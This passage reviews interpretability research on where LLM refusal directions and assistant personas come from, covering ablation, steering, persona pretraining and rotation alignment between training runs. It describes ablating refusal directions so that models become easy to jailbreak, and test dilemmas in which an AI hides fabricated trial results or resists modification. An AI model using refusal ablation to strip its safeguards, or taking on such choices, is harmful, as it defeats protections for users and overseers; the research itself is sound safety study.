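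Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method, "not just data", but the data also differed. The two supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, all from the safety dataset. The models trained on reasoning text also had that text as extra training data, and they may have learned something from it that wasn't in the short answers.

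To isolate the effect of refusal data, the study needs a fourth version of each model, fine-tuned only on the 16,000 ordinary requests. Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, and if ordinary conversations alone moved the direction as far, refusals would not be the reason it moved. Adding this version would take three more fine-tuning runs and no new pretraining.

The base models also refused at different rates before fine-tuning. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen3's base model refused 17.2%, compared with 6.0% for Llama's and 0.4% for Gemma's. Qwen3 may have learned more from assistant conversations during pretraining, but these figures alone can't confirm that.

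*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of OLMo 3 7B's final refusal direction was already present in the base model. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the finished assistant's was 0.155, an angle of 81 degrees. Each direction was stable when recomputed from half of the prompts, so noise can't explain the low similarity. The similarity was still about twice what unrelated directions with a similar spread would usually reach (0.070), so the base model had a weak precursor of the final direction.

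Across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of base training, the base model's direction settled into its final form, but its similarity to the assistant's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built a largely new refusal direction.

All 13 checkpoints come from the stage in which OLMo 3 trains on long documents, after midtraining had introduced instruction data and example conversations, so they can't show whether the precursor appeared or changed when training began to include those conversations. Taking the same measurement before and after midtraining would be a better test of the dialogue hypothesis.

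As a comparison, Reblitz-Richardson used a set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. Their cosine similarity with their final form was 0.869 by step 1,000 and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757. There is still a large gap between this figure and refusal's 0.155, and the comparison is fair because both are measured between a base model and a post-trained one.

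The base model's direction may still affect refusal despite the low cosine similarity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early persona vectors were also far from the final ones and still steered the assistant, and Maruyama and Pace's early harmfulness directions had some effect on refusal in the same OLMo model. Reblitz-Richardson didn't add the base direction to either model, so the measurement shows that post-training changed the direction but doesn't show that it created the ability to refuse.

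### Recognising harm and refusing

These findings make more sense if a model recognises harm in one way and refuses in another. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined chat models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, after the markers that signal the end of the user's message. Removing those markers made the models refuse much less often.

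A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal can't be told apart in those cases. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes, where it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so those for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept, and the same request resembled other accepted ones.

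This gave two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues described a user's request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

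A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that "No" is itself a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction might simply make the model more likely to say it. The researchers agreed that this was possible. Their slides support this explanation, since adding the direction to a question about making a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is unlikely to reflect the model's judgement about bombs. The test therefore doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, but it does show that the two directions push the answer opposite ways, which they wouldn't do if they represented the same thing.

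The harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal directions did. Joad and colleagues similarly concluded that different kinds of refusal share a large common component. This is the expected pattern if a model detects fraud and violence through different features but refuses both in much the same way.

The separation is clearer in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that should lead to opposite judgements, copied part of the activations from one request to the other, and measured how much refusal and moral judgement changed. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that copying this part had the same effect as copying all the activations.

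| Model | Harm direction: effect on refusal | Moral directions: effect on refusal | Moral directions: effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Reblitz-Richardson interprets this to mean that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and uses little of the model's other information about morality. But the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what triggers refusal in OLMo is unidentified. With 42 pairs, the difference between refusal and judgement is also uncertain. In Llama, refusal and moral judgement seem to use much the same information. Ablating Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions made almost no difference. Ablating OLMo's refusal direction left its moral judgement nearly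 unchanged.

Reblitz-Richardson also added a harm direction to Llama 3.1 8B. This changed 23% of the model's judgements in the first test, but the effect disappeared in a second test that matched the harm direction's strength to that of a random direction. Adding a harm direction to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 33% of its judgements.

### Does refusal data connect the two?

Pretraining may teach a model to recognise harm, while refusal data teach it to decline harmful requests. If so, a base model would have a harmfulness direction that has little effect on refusal until post-training connects the two. This would explain why Maruyama and Pace could influence the finished assistant with directions from early in pretraining, even though Labunets found no working refusal direction in a base model.

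If a model refuses only when its sense of harm is connected to refusal, strengthening that sense should not produce refusals in a model without the connection. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested this by disabling the components that produce refusals in a chat model and then amplifying its harmfulness direction up to twenty times. The model still didn't refuse, though the same direction did trigger refusals of instructions when the components were working. This is good evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps in a finished model. However, disabling these components isn't equivalent to never teaching the model to refuse, because pretraining could have built part of them.

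Further training can apparently strengthen the connection between the harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties the two together, and it reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Zhao and colleagues found that training can also weaken the connection. After models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, their internal representation of harmfulness was still largely intact.

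One difficulty with the idea that a refusal direction depends on refusal data is that LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse some harmful requests without chat training. Ordinary text must therefore teach at least a weak connection between harmful requests and refusal, perhaps because stories and forums contain people who decline to do terrible things. Refusal data would then make refusal more reliable and the direction much more concentrated.

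The amount of assistant text in pretraining might explain why the models differ. Kissane and colleagues found that base and chat models shared a refusal mechanism in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which may have been trained on plenty of assistant text, but mostly didn't in LLaMA 1. OLMo 3's midtraining included example conversations, yet its refusal direction changed almost completely, so the amount of such text can't be the whole explanation unless OLMo 3 had too little of it. These four models differ in too many ways to settle the question.

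The other difficulty is that nobody has shown that recognition forms without refusals in the training data. Reblitz-Richardson found that a probe could identify moral content with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint, including one after only 1,000 steps. A score that high so early probably reflects differences in wording, as it did for Maruyama and Pace. And OLMo 3's pretraining text surely contained refusals from the beginning. A model could probably learn about poison from chemistry books and crime novels without seeing anyone refuse to explain it, but this is still an assumption.

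### The missing condition

No published experiment seems to have trained a chat model without refusals at any stage and then tested it for a refusal direction. In the two-by-two design, the column without refusals in post-training is empty.

Filling much of that column would take little compute. Maini and colleagues pretrained otherwise similar models with and without refusal dialogues. Their post-training combined UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, with two safety datasets, so an experimenter could repeat it with UltraChat alone. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat conversations, and some of them probably contain refusals, so the dataset would need an audit first. A third base model, with moral education articles in place of the refusal dialogues, would provide the placebo, but it would require a new pretraining run.

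The experimenter would then measure harmfulness and refusal separately in each model. For harmfulness, they would use matched prompts and Zhao and colleagues' "Certainly" or "No" question to test whether the model recognises harm and whether the direction changes its judgement. For refusal, they would add the direction while the model processes harmless requests and count how many it declines.

A chat model trained without refusals may also give a poor estimate of its own refusal direction. The experimenter could therefore take the direction from a second model, trained from the same base model but with refusals in its post-training data. If this direction makes the first model decline harmless requests, then pretraining had already taught it how to refuse, and refusal training mostly teaches a model when to do so. If it doesn't, but the harmfulness direction still changes the first model's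 judgements, the result would strongly support the reconciliation.

The web text used to pretrain these models contains human refusals, so even a result showing that the refusal direction comes from pretraining would leave open whether the model learned to decline from those examples or from something more general. Answering that would require pretraining a new model on text without refusals, and no available filter can reliably find them all.

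## What does adding persona data to pretraining change?

An experimenter who adds text to a corpus knows exactly what went in, so the experiment doesn't need a perfect filter. In a method they call Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues inserted an assistant's values into the pretraining text of several small models, gave all the models the same post-training, and compared the resulting assistants.

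### Five training runs

The values come from a constitution of 35 short articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy. A language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it, citing the articles that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. The researchers added them to about 10% of the documents, split evenly between harmful and harmless text, so reflections made up about 0.55% of the 500 billion training tokens.

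A special token comes before each reflection, and the same token later opens the assistant's turns in a chat. The researchers prevented the model from using the reflection as context when predicting the rest of the document, so it could learn from a reflection only by predicting it.

They trained five models with 3 billion parameters:

| Model | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Included | None |
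| Filtered | Loss masked | None |
| Early | Included | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Included | Only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Included | Both, so each one twice |

Post-training was supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The language model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, following the same constitution.

The early and late models were trained on the same reflections. The early model trained on them over 254,000 steps, mostly at the full learning rate, and the late model over about 73,000 steps, while the learning rate fell to zero. A difference between the models could therefore come from the learning rate as well as the timing. Inserting the reflections halfway through pretraining, at the full rate, would help separate these explanations.

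### Early reflections changed values, late ones didn't

To test how well the models followed the constitution, Minder and colleagues wrote 678 multiple-choice questions that don't mention it. In one, a town wants more households to compost their food scraps. The correct option is to publish the landfill savings and let people decide, while one wrong option shames households by telling them most of their neighbours already compost. The early model answered 66.7% correctly and the plain model 55.2%. On the 217 hardest questions, the early model led the plain one by about 18 percentage points and the late one by about 14.

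The second test used moral dilemmas from an existing dataset. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The early model chose the risky action (here, hiding the results) about 18 points less often than the plain model. Late reflections alone brought no improvement. The early model led except in dilemmas about resisting human attempts to modify the AI, where the plain model did best.

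These scores measure preferences between given options, not what the models would do unprompted. When asked to answer with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it was. Minder and colleagues therefore showed each constitution question in four different orders and added up the log-probabilities:

score of an option = Σ over the four orders of log p(that option's letter)

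Each option appears once in each position, which cancels the preference for the first letter. They used a similar correction for the dilemmas.

In their answers to the dilemmas, models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. The first group's rankings matched the constitution's on 75% and 65% of the pairs of values that could be compared, against 28–32% for the other models. With only 16 values, though, none of these figures differs significantly from chance.

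Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. All three models with reflections resisted them better than the plain and filtered models did, and the late model did at least as well as the early one. The models refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more of everything.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0% to 60%. Early reflections improved the value scores at every level. Jailbreak resistance rose sharply with the first few safety examples and changed little beyond 5%. The models with 0% come close to the missing condition for refusal, a chat model never trained to refuse. But the generator followed a constitution, so it may well have declined some of the ordinary requests. The researchers also didn't test these models for a refusal direction.

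### Did the first-person voice matter?

Smaller versions of the experiment, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, tested which features of the reflections mattered. Training on third-person comments or simple summaries left constitution scores close to the plain model's. The generator that wrote the reflections also wrote these texts, so familiarity with its style isn't enough to explain the gain in constitution following. Reflections that gave reasons for refusing led to weaker jailbreak resistance than the standard reflections did, though they improved the dilemma scores.

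These controls can't show what caused the 18-point gain on the dilemmas, because that gain barely appeared in the smaller models. Finding the cause would require training the third-person and summary versions again at 3 billion parameters.

### Persona binding

*Persona binding* is the researchers' name for the step in which post-training attaches the assistant to the persona from pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the early and plain models hardly differed:

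| Early model's advantage over the plain model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the constitution | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Fewer risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

This looks like an interaction between pretraining and post-training, but some of the increase could come from the prompts. The base models received the questions as plain text, apparently without the marker that introduces the persona, so nothing prompted them to answer as this character. Putting the marker before the answer would be a fairer test of what they had learned.

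Minder and colleagues got better evidence by keeping the fine-tuning prompts but replacing the constitution-based answers with the original ones from the source datasets. The early model's special advantage on the dilemmas then disappeared. Using a different marker for the assistant's turns made little difference, so the persona seems to become tied to the assistant mostly through the content or style of the answers.

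They also tested whether something learned only in pretraining could affect the assistant's behavior. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited it and post-trained the models again. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the plain model never did.

The citations must have come from the reflections, since the fine-tuning data no longer contained them. But the plain model had no source for those article numbers, so it was bound to score zero. The test shows that an association between a topic and a numbered rule survived post-training, but not that a value did. To check for the value itself, a judge could score whether the answers follow the missing article, with the citations hidden. The plain model could then score above zero, which would make the comparison more informative.

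### Removing the refusal direction

Minder and colleagues next removed each post-trained model's refusal direction from its weights. All the models became easy to jailbreak, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. Replacing the chat format with a few plain questions and answers had a similar effect without changing the weights.

The value scores fell too, but the models with early reflections kept most of their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. This doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that values sit deeper than refusals. Both value tests involve choosing between options, so a model that can no longer refuse could still do well on them. The researchers also didn't ablate a direction for values, and honesty might collapse as easily as refusal if someone found the right direction and ablated it.

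Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect. The models then complied with 20–60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%. The early models' value scores fell but stayed higher than the other models'. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage.

The ablation result rules out one explanation for the dilemma scores, that early reflections only strengthened refusal. This matters because a study of OLMo 3 7B found that apparent changes in values can be mostly changes in refusal.

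### When a value vector mostly measures refusal

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the model's values through post-training. According to the longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, they used 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A judge decided which value each answer favoured, and a standard model for ranking competitors turned the results into a score s for each value:

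probability that value i beats value j = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Sun and colleagues could predict the changes during DPO without training a model. For each pair of answers in the DPO data, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They measured how far the average difference pointed along a vector for each value. The predicted ranking of the changes had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual ranking.

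Most of the change was a fall in refusals. For some values, nearly all the answers that best expressed the value were refusals. For instance, a model could show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy something. When the model refused less, it seemed to show less respect for intellectual property and less of every other value the test measured this way.

Value vectors that share a component can give misleading results. Suppose the first number in an activation represents refusal, and the vectors for two values are (4, 1) and (4, −1). If DPO shifts activations by (−2, 0), the dot product of the shift with each vector is −8. Both values appear to fall by the same amount, although only refusal has changed. The value vectors in the OLMo study also shared a large component.

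According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the interpretability company Goodfire also found that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests. Sun and colleagues also built a second test without refusals. Changes in values on that test were still somewhat correlated with refusal, so a broader tendency towards caution may also be involved.

Anyone looking for an "honesty vector" should build it from pairs of answers in which neither is a refusal, and check that steering with it still affects honesty after the refusal direction has been ablated. Without these precautions, the point in training when the honesty vector seems to emerge could actually be when refusal emerges.

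### Dating a persona vector with the released models

Minder and colleagues measured behaviour throughout pretraining but didn't track a persona vector. Their experiment shows that early reflections changed the assistant's choices, but it doesn't show whether they did so by creating a persona vector, by strengthening an existing one or in some other way.

EPFL DLAB, the Swiss university lab behind the project, has publicly released the models needed to answer this question: the base models, chat models and pretraining checkpoints for all five recipes. The page for the early model, dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base*, lists 11 checkpoints. The first is at step 25,000, after 49 billion tokens, and most of the others are 25,000 steps apart.

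An experimenter could choose a trait that the constitution encourages, such as honesty, and one that it doesn't mention, such as humour. At each checkpoint of the early and plain models, they would compute a vector for each trait from the same prewritten text, then add each vector to the checkpoint it came from and measure the effect. Because the two models were trained on the same documents in the same order, the reflections would be the likely cause if the honesty vector became stronger only in the early model while the humour vector developed similarly in both. A second measurement, with the marker in the prompt, would show whether the honesty vector is specific to the new persona. This second measurement would work only in the models with reflections, since the plain base model never learned what the marker means.

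The checkpoints are too far apart to show when persona vectors emerge if they emerge early. Persona vectors in OLMo 3 already worked after 13 billion tokens, and if the same is true here, both models will have them by the first checkpoint. Rerunning the first 25,000 steps with more frequent checkpoints would take about a tenth of the original compute, or roughly 620 GPU-hours per model.

According to the page for dlab-spp's *mt-3b-base*, the late model branched off from the plain model at step 225,000, and there are checkpoints 0, 25,000, 50,000 and 72,895 steps after the branch. This makes for a cleaner starting point, because the weights at the branch are the plain model's own and any new direction must have formed afterwards. The plain model's last checkpoints provide a comparison, though they cover fewer steps.

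An experimenter could test persona binding directly in the finished assistants by taking a vector for the persona from the early base model, ablating it in the early assistant, and checking whether the 18-point advantage on the dilemmas disappears. If it did, and ablating random directions had no such effect, this would be good evidence that the assistant depends on a representation from pretraining.

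### The assistant direction in base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's persona in ordinary models, without changing the training data. They asked three chat models of 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and averaged each model's activations over its answers. The main difference between characters ran from theatrical or fantastical ones to sober professionals, and the model's default persona was close to the professional end. They defined the assistant axis as

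a = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over the played characters)

Steering changed how the models described themselves. When told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still said it was a language model, but when steered away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant persona made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

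There are two pieces of evidence that base models already have this direction. In the first, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B text that the chat version had written in character, and the main differences between characters were nearly identical in the two models. The base model could therefore distinguish the characters in text it was given, but this doesn't show that it would use the same direction when generating its own text.

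For the second, they took the axis from chat models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When the base models completed openings such as "My job is to", this steering made the speaker more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious mission. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant direction comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

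The steering results show that the base models respond sensibly to the direction, but not which training text they learned it from. Both models date from 2024, so they could have learned it from text written by polite chatbots as well as by polite consultants. Repeating the test on a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help separate the two sources.

### Text about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up its behaviour from what people write about AI, including science fiction and warnings from safety researchers. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another had most text about AI filtered out. The other two had about 1% extra text, made up of invented articles, stories and papers in which AI behaved well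 for one model and badly for the other.

Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents were based on one set of questions, with thousands of documents per question. The other set had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
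|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Both models were trained on similar amounts of invented text about the same situations, so the 42-point difference on the matching questions probably comes from how the AI behaves in the documents. The gap was still 34 points on the other questions, so the models hadn't just memorised answers.

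The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, much of it unrelated to badly behaved AI, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. The ordinary model also came from an earlier project, and the models with added text were trained on the documents in a different order.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, even though its base version had been the worst of the four. A base model's behaviour therefore doesn't reliably predict the assistant's.

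Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples late in training worked nearly as well as adding them early. After post-training, a model trained on the examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that received them only in the last 1% of training. The second model used about a tenth as much invented text. However, late reflections did not help on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas.

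Differences between the tests may explain much of this disagreement. The invented documents describe AIs making the kind of choice in the test questions, whereas the reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to apply their values to AI dilemmas itself. It seems plausible that recent examples are enough when the test resembles them, and that broader generalisation takes longer. This could also explain why third-person text worked for Tice and colleagues but not in the smaller runs with reflections. Both sets of models are public, so it would be easy to check by testing each group's models on the other's questions.

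### Which claims about origin have causal support?

Both controlled experiments varied the pretraining data and kept post-training the same, so they can support claims about cause.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text added to pretraining can change the finished assistant's choices | Good causal evidence from two groups, with one training run per condition |
| The text has to be there from early on | Mixed: true for Minder and colleagues' value tests, but not for jailbreaks or for Tice and colleagues' questions |
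| Ordinary writing about AI makes models choose worse actions | Some causal evidence, from a very broad filter |
| The assistant direction comes from helpful people in pretraining text | Base models respond to the direction, but nobody has varied the text |
| Added persona text creates or strengthens a persona vector | Untested |

The experiments show that reflections and invented stories can shape an assistant, but ordinary models get their characters from some other mixture of text, which the experiments don't identify. Filtering out text about AI is closer to a test of where an ordinary model's behaviour comes from. The base model trained without most of that text still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the questions with matching documents, so some of that tendency must have another source, perhaps stories about people.

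The results also weaken the hypothesis that personas come entirely from post-training. Models with identical post-training made different choices because of what they had learned before it. But the reflections had little visible effect on choices in the dilemmas until fine-tuning used matching answers, so post-training seems to determine how much a persona from pretraining affects the assistant.

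## Would a second run on the same data give the same direction?

The experiments with reflections and with stories about AI trained one model per condition. When two such models behave differently, the data may be the reason. But two models trained on identical data also differ, because chance enters through the initial weights, the order of the documents and tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic. For any measurement, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses,

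observed difference = effect of the data + chance deviation of run 1 − chance deviation of run 2

One pair of runs gives the value of the left-hand side but can't separate the terms on the right. Testing the two models on more prompts doesn't help, since it only measures the same two deviations more precisely. Learning how large the deviations are requires training several models on the same data.

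Chang and colleagues tested this with three 1B models pretrained on the same data from different seeds. They made four copies of each model, gave the copies the same safety training in different orders, and then ablated each copy's refusal direction, measured at one fixed layer and token position. Copies of one pretraining run failed to refuse 43–51% of plain harmful requests, while copies of the other two failed to refuse 90–95%. An experimenter with only a single pair of runs, trained on different data, could easily have mistaken a gap this large for an effect of the data.

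Most of the gap came from using the same layer and position for every model. When the researchers chose the best layer and position for each model, ablation raised the failure rate to 80–98% in all twelve models. A layer chosen on a pilot run may therefore work poorly on the next run. In an onset study, it is safer to fix the procedure for choosing the layer and apply it to every run using separate prompts.

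### Which requests models refuse, and how many

The main experiment covered 150 chat models, two from each of DataDecide's 75 base models (25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each). Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts designed to get around safety training. A judge model counted the answers that were not refusals.

This gave every model a list of 3,212 failure rates. The researchers correlated the lists for each pair of models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

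| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. A model's failure rates identified its pretraining run among all 75 every time, but they identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run only 48% of the time.

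The data mattered more for how often models failed. The recipe accounted for about 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the average level. If one model fails on three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another fails on them 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, their failure rates have a correlation of 1 even though the second model's average is 20 points higher.

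The 49% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. With a different judge model, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. For harmless prompts, the run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. So the results of steering tests that count refusals of harmless requests seem to depend heavily on the particular run.

Refusals in the training data may still have a substantial effect on which requests a model refuses, since none of the 25 recipes isolates them. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public ones. Two models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety examples correlated at only 0.558. This is lower than the correlation between two separate runs with the same safety examples, so the main results hold only when the safety data stay fixed. Nearly all of the shortfall came from one set of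 test prompts, probably because the original safety data included training examples from the same source.

### Repeating the seed doesn't repeat the run

A DataDecide seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 1B models twice more from its original seed. Runs from the same seed can still differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow over a long run. Models from different runs of this seed correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run.

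They also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run. Both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Giving paired runs the same initial weights and document order removes little of the chance variation between them, at least in which prompts a model refuses, so the experimenter should treat the two runs as almost independent and repeat both. Matching them is still good practice, because it makes the step 0 check possible and rules out a systematic difference in document order.

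The pattern was similar in smaller models trained on the main data recipe:

| Model size | Copies of one pretraining run | Separate runs on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.988 | 0.784 |
| 300M | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| 1B | 0.985 | 0.814 |

### Why raw cosines mean little

The refusal directions look even less repeatable. Chang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between the directions of two copies of one pretraining run. Between separate runs on the same data, the average was −0.02, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02 (1/√2048), so the directions from separate runs were about as similar as random ones.

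We can't tell from these cosines whether the runs represent refusal differently, because separately trained models use different coordinates. A layer reads the residual stream by taking dot products with its weights. Once the scaling factors in the normalisation steps are folded into the neighbouring weights, you could rotate every activation, and all the weights that read or write them, in the same way without changing any of these dot products or the model's output. Nothing in training favours one of these equivalent versions strongly enough to make separate runs agree on it.

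Suppose two models represent harmfulness and prompt length in the same way, except that model B's coordinates are turned by 90 degrees:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Harmful, short | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Harmless, long | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| Harmless, short | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The difference in means is (6, 0) in model A and (0, 6) in model B. The cosine between these two vectors is 0, although the models behave identically. Adding A's vector to B would change what B represents about length, but not what it represents about harmfulness.

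### Fitting a rotation

Shared inputs make it possible to recover the turn. The usual method is called orthogonal Procrustes:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same tokens.
2. Put them in two matrices, A and B, so that each row holds the two models' activations for the same token. Subtract each model's average.
3. Find the rotation R that brings A as close as possible to B:

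   R = the orthogonal matrix that minimises ‖AR − B‖

4. Multiply model A's direction by R. The result is in model B's coordinates, where the experimenter can compare it with B's own direction or use it for steering.

Step 3 has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. R may include a reflection, which also preserves lengths and angles. In the example, R turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so A's direction (6, 0) becomes (0, 6) and the cosine rises from 0 to 1.

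There is good evidence that one rotation captures much of the difference between separately trained models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models each trained on a single language. Matching items across two models by their raw activations succeeded 0.2% of the time, and a single rotation raised this to 88.7%. More flexible maps reproduced the activations more closely but gave fewer correct matches.

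Chang and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction rotates between runs by ablating one run's direction in a model from another run. They compared the resulting rise in failures to refuse with the rise from ablating the model's own direction, as a ratio, so a value of 1 means the two directions had an equal effect.

| Direction ablated | Average effect |
|---|---|
| From a copy of the same pretraining run, unrotated | 1.01 |
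| From another run, unrotated | 0.00 |
| From another run, rotated | 0.90 |
| From another run, with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.04 |

The rotated direction met the researchers' criterion for success in 11 of 12 models, so a second run on the same data seems to give a refusal direction that plays a similar role, in different coordinates.

It is less clear whether this is the *same* direction. In three models, rotated directions were 0.90–1.20 times as effective as the model's own directions, even though the cosine between them was only about 0.5. In three others, the cosines were above 0.9, but the rotated directions were only 0.59–0.79 times as effective. The angle also depended on the text used for the fit. About half of the tokens were chat-format markers, identical in every prompt. Without them, the cosine between the rotated direction and one run's own directions fell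 from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry the direction over, but that this doesn't show that the rotated direction is the other model's own.

The choice of a rotation over a more flexible map comes from Bosco and Srinivasan (2026). *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* transfers refusal directions between models with quite different architectures. They point out that a flexible map could construct the target model's refusal direction even if the source model had nothing like it, and argue that a rotation can't. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, a harmfulness probe transferred between models had an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than chance, instead of 1.00.

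A rotation is a stricter test, but it can still turn any single direction into any other. Chang and colleagues fitted their rotation on harmful and harmless instructions, so the fit partly involved aligning the contrast that defines the refusal direction. Mismatching the prompts may remove that contrast along with everything else. It would be more convincing to fit the rotation on ordinary text with no harmful requests and then test whether the refusal direction still carries over.

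### Comparing runs without a rotation

Another approach is to measure the same prompts in each model along that model's own refusal direction and compare the results. Chang and colleagues expressed each prompt's position as a number of standard deviations from the model's average. They then edited one model during generation so that each prompt had the same relative position as in a model from another run.

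The edit raised the correlation between the two models' failure rates from about 0.82 to about 0.90, compared with 0.98 for copies of one run. Over 12 such comparisons, it closed 49% of the gap on average. Giving the values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike, so the edit's effect depended on matching each value to its prompt. About half of the difference in which prompts the runs refused therefore depended on how far each prompt moved the model along its refusal direction.

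### Steering with another run's vector

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. The fitted rotations between them were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The paper also tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on one seed's activations reconstructed another seed's worse than a constant guess at most layers, but after rotation it recovered 85–99% of their variance.

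McCann also built three steering vectors in one model, for sentiment, for which of two people a sentence refers to, and for large versus small numbers, and added them unchanged to the others. They changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. This shows that a steering vector can have a large effect in a model where it no longer has its original meaning. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the test measured only how much the predictions changed, so it doesn't show that a positive-sentiment vector made another model negative. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but doesn't report steering results for rotated ones, so the best evidence that rotation restores the original effect is the ablation test by Chang and colleagues.

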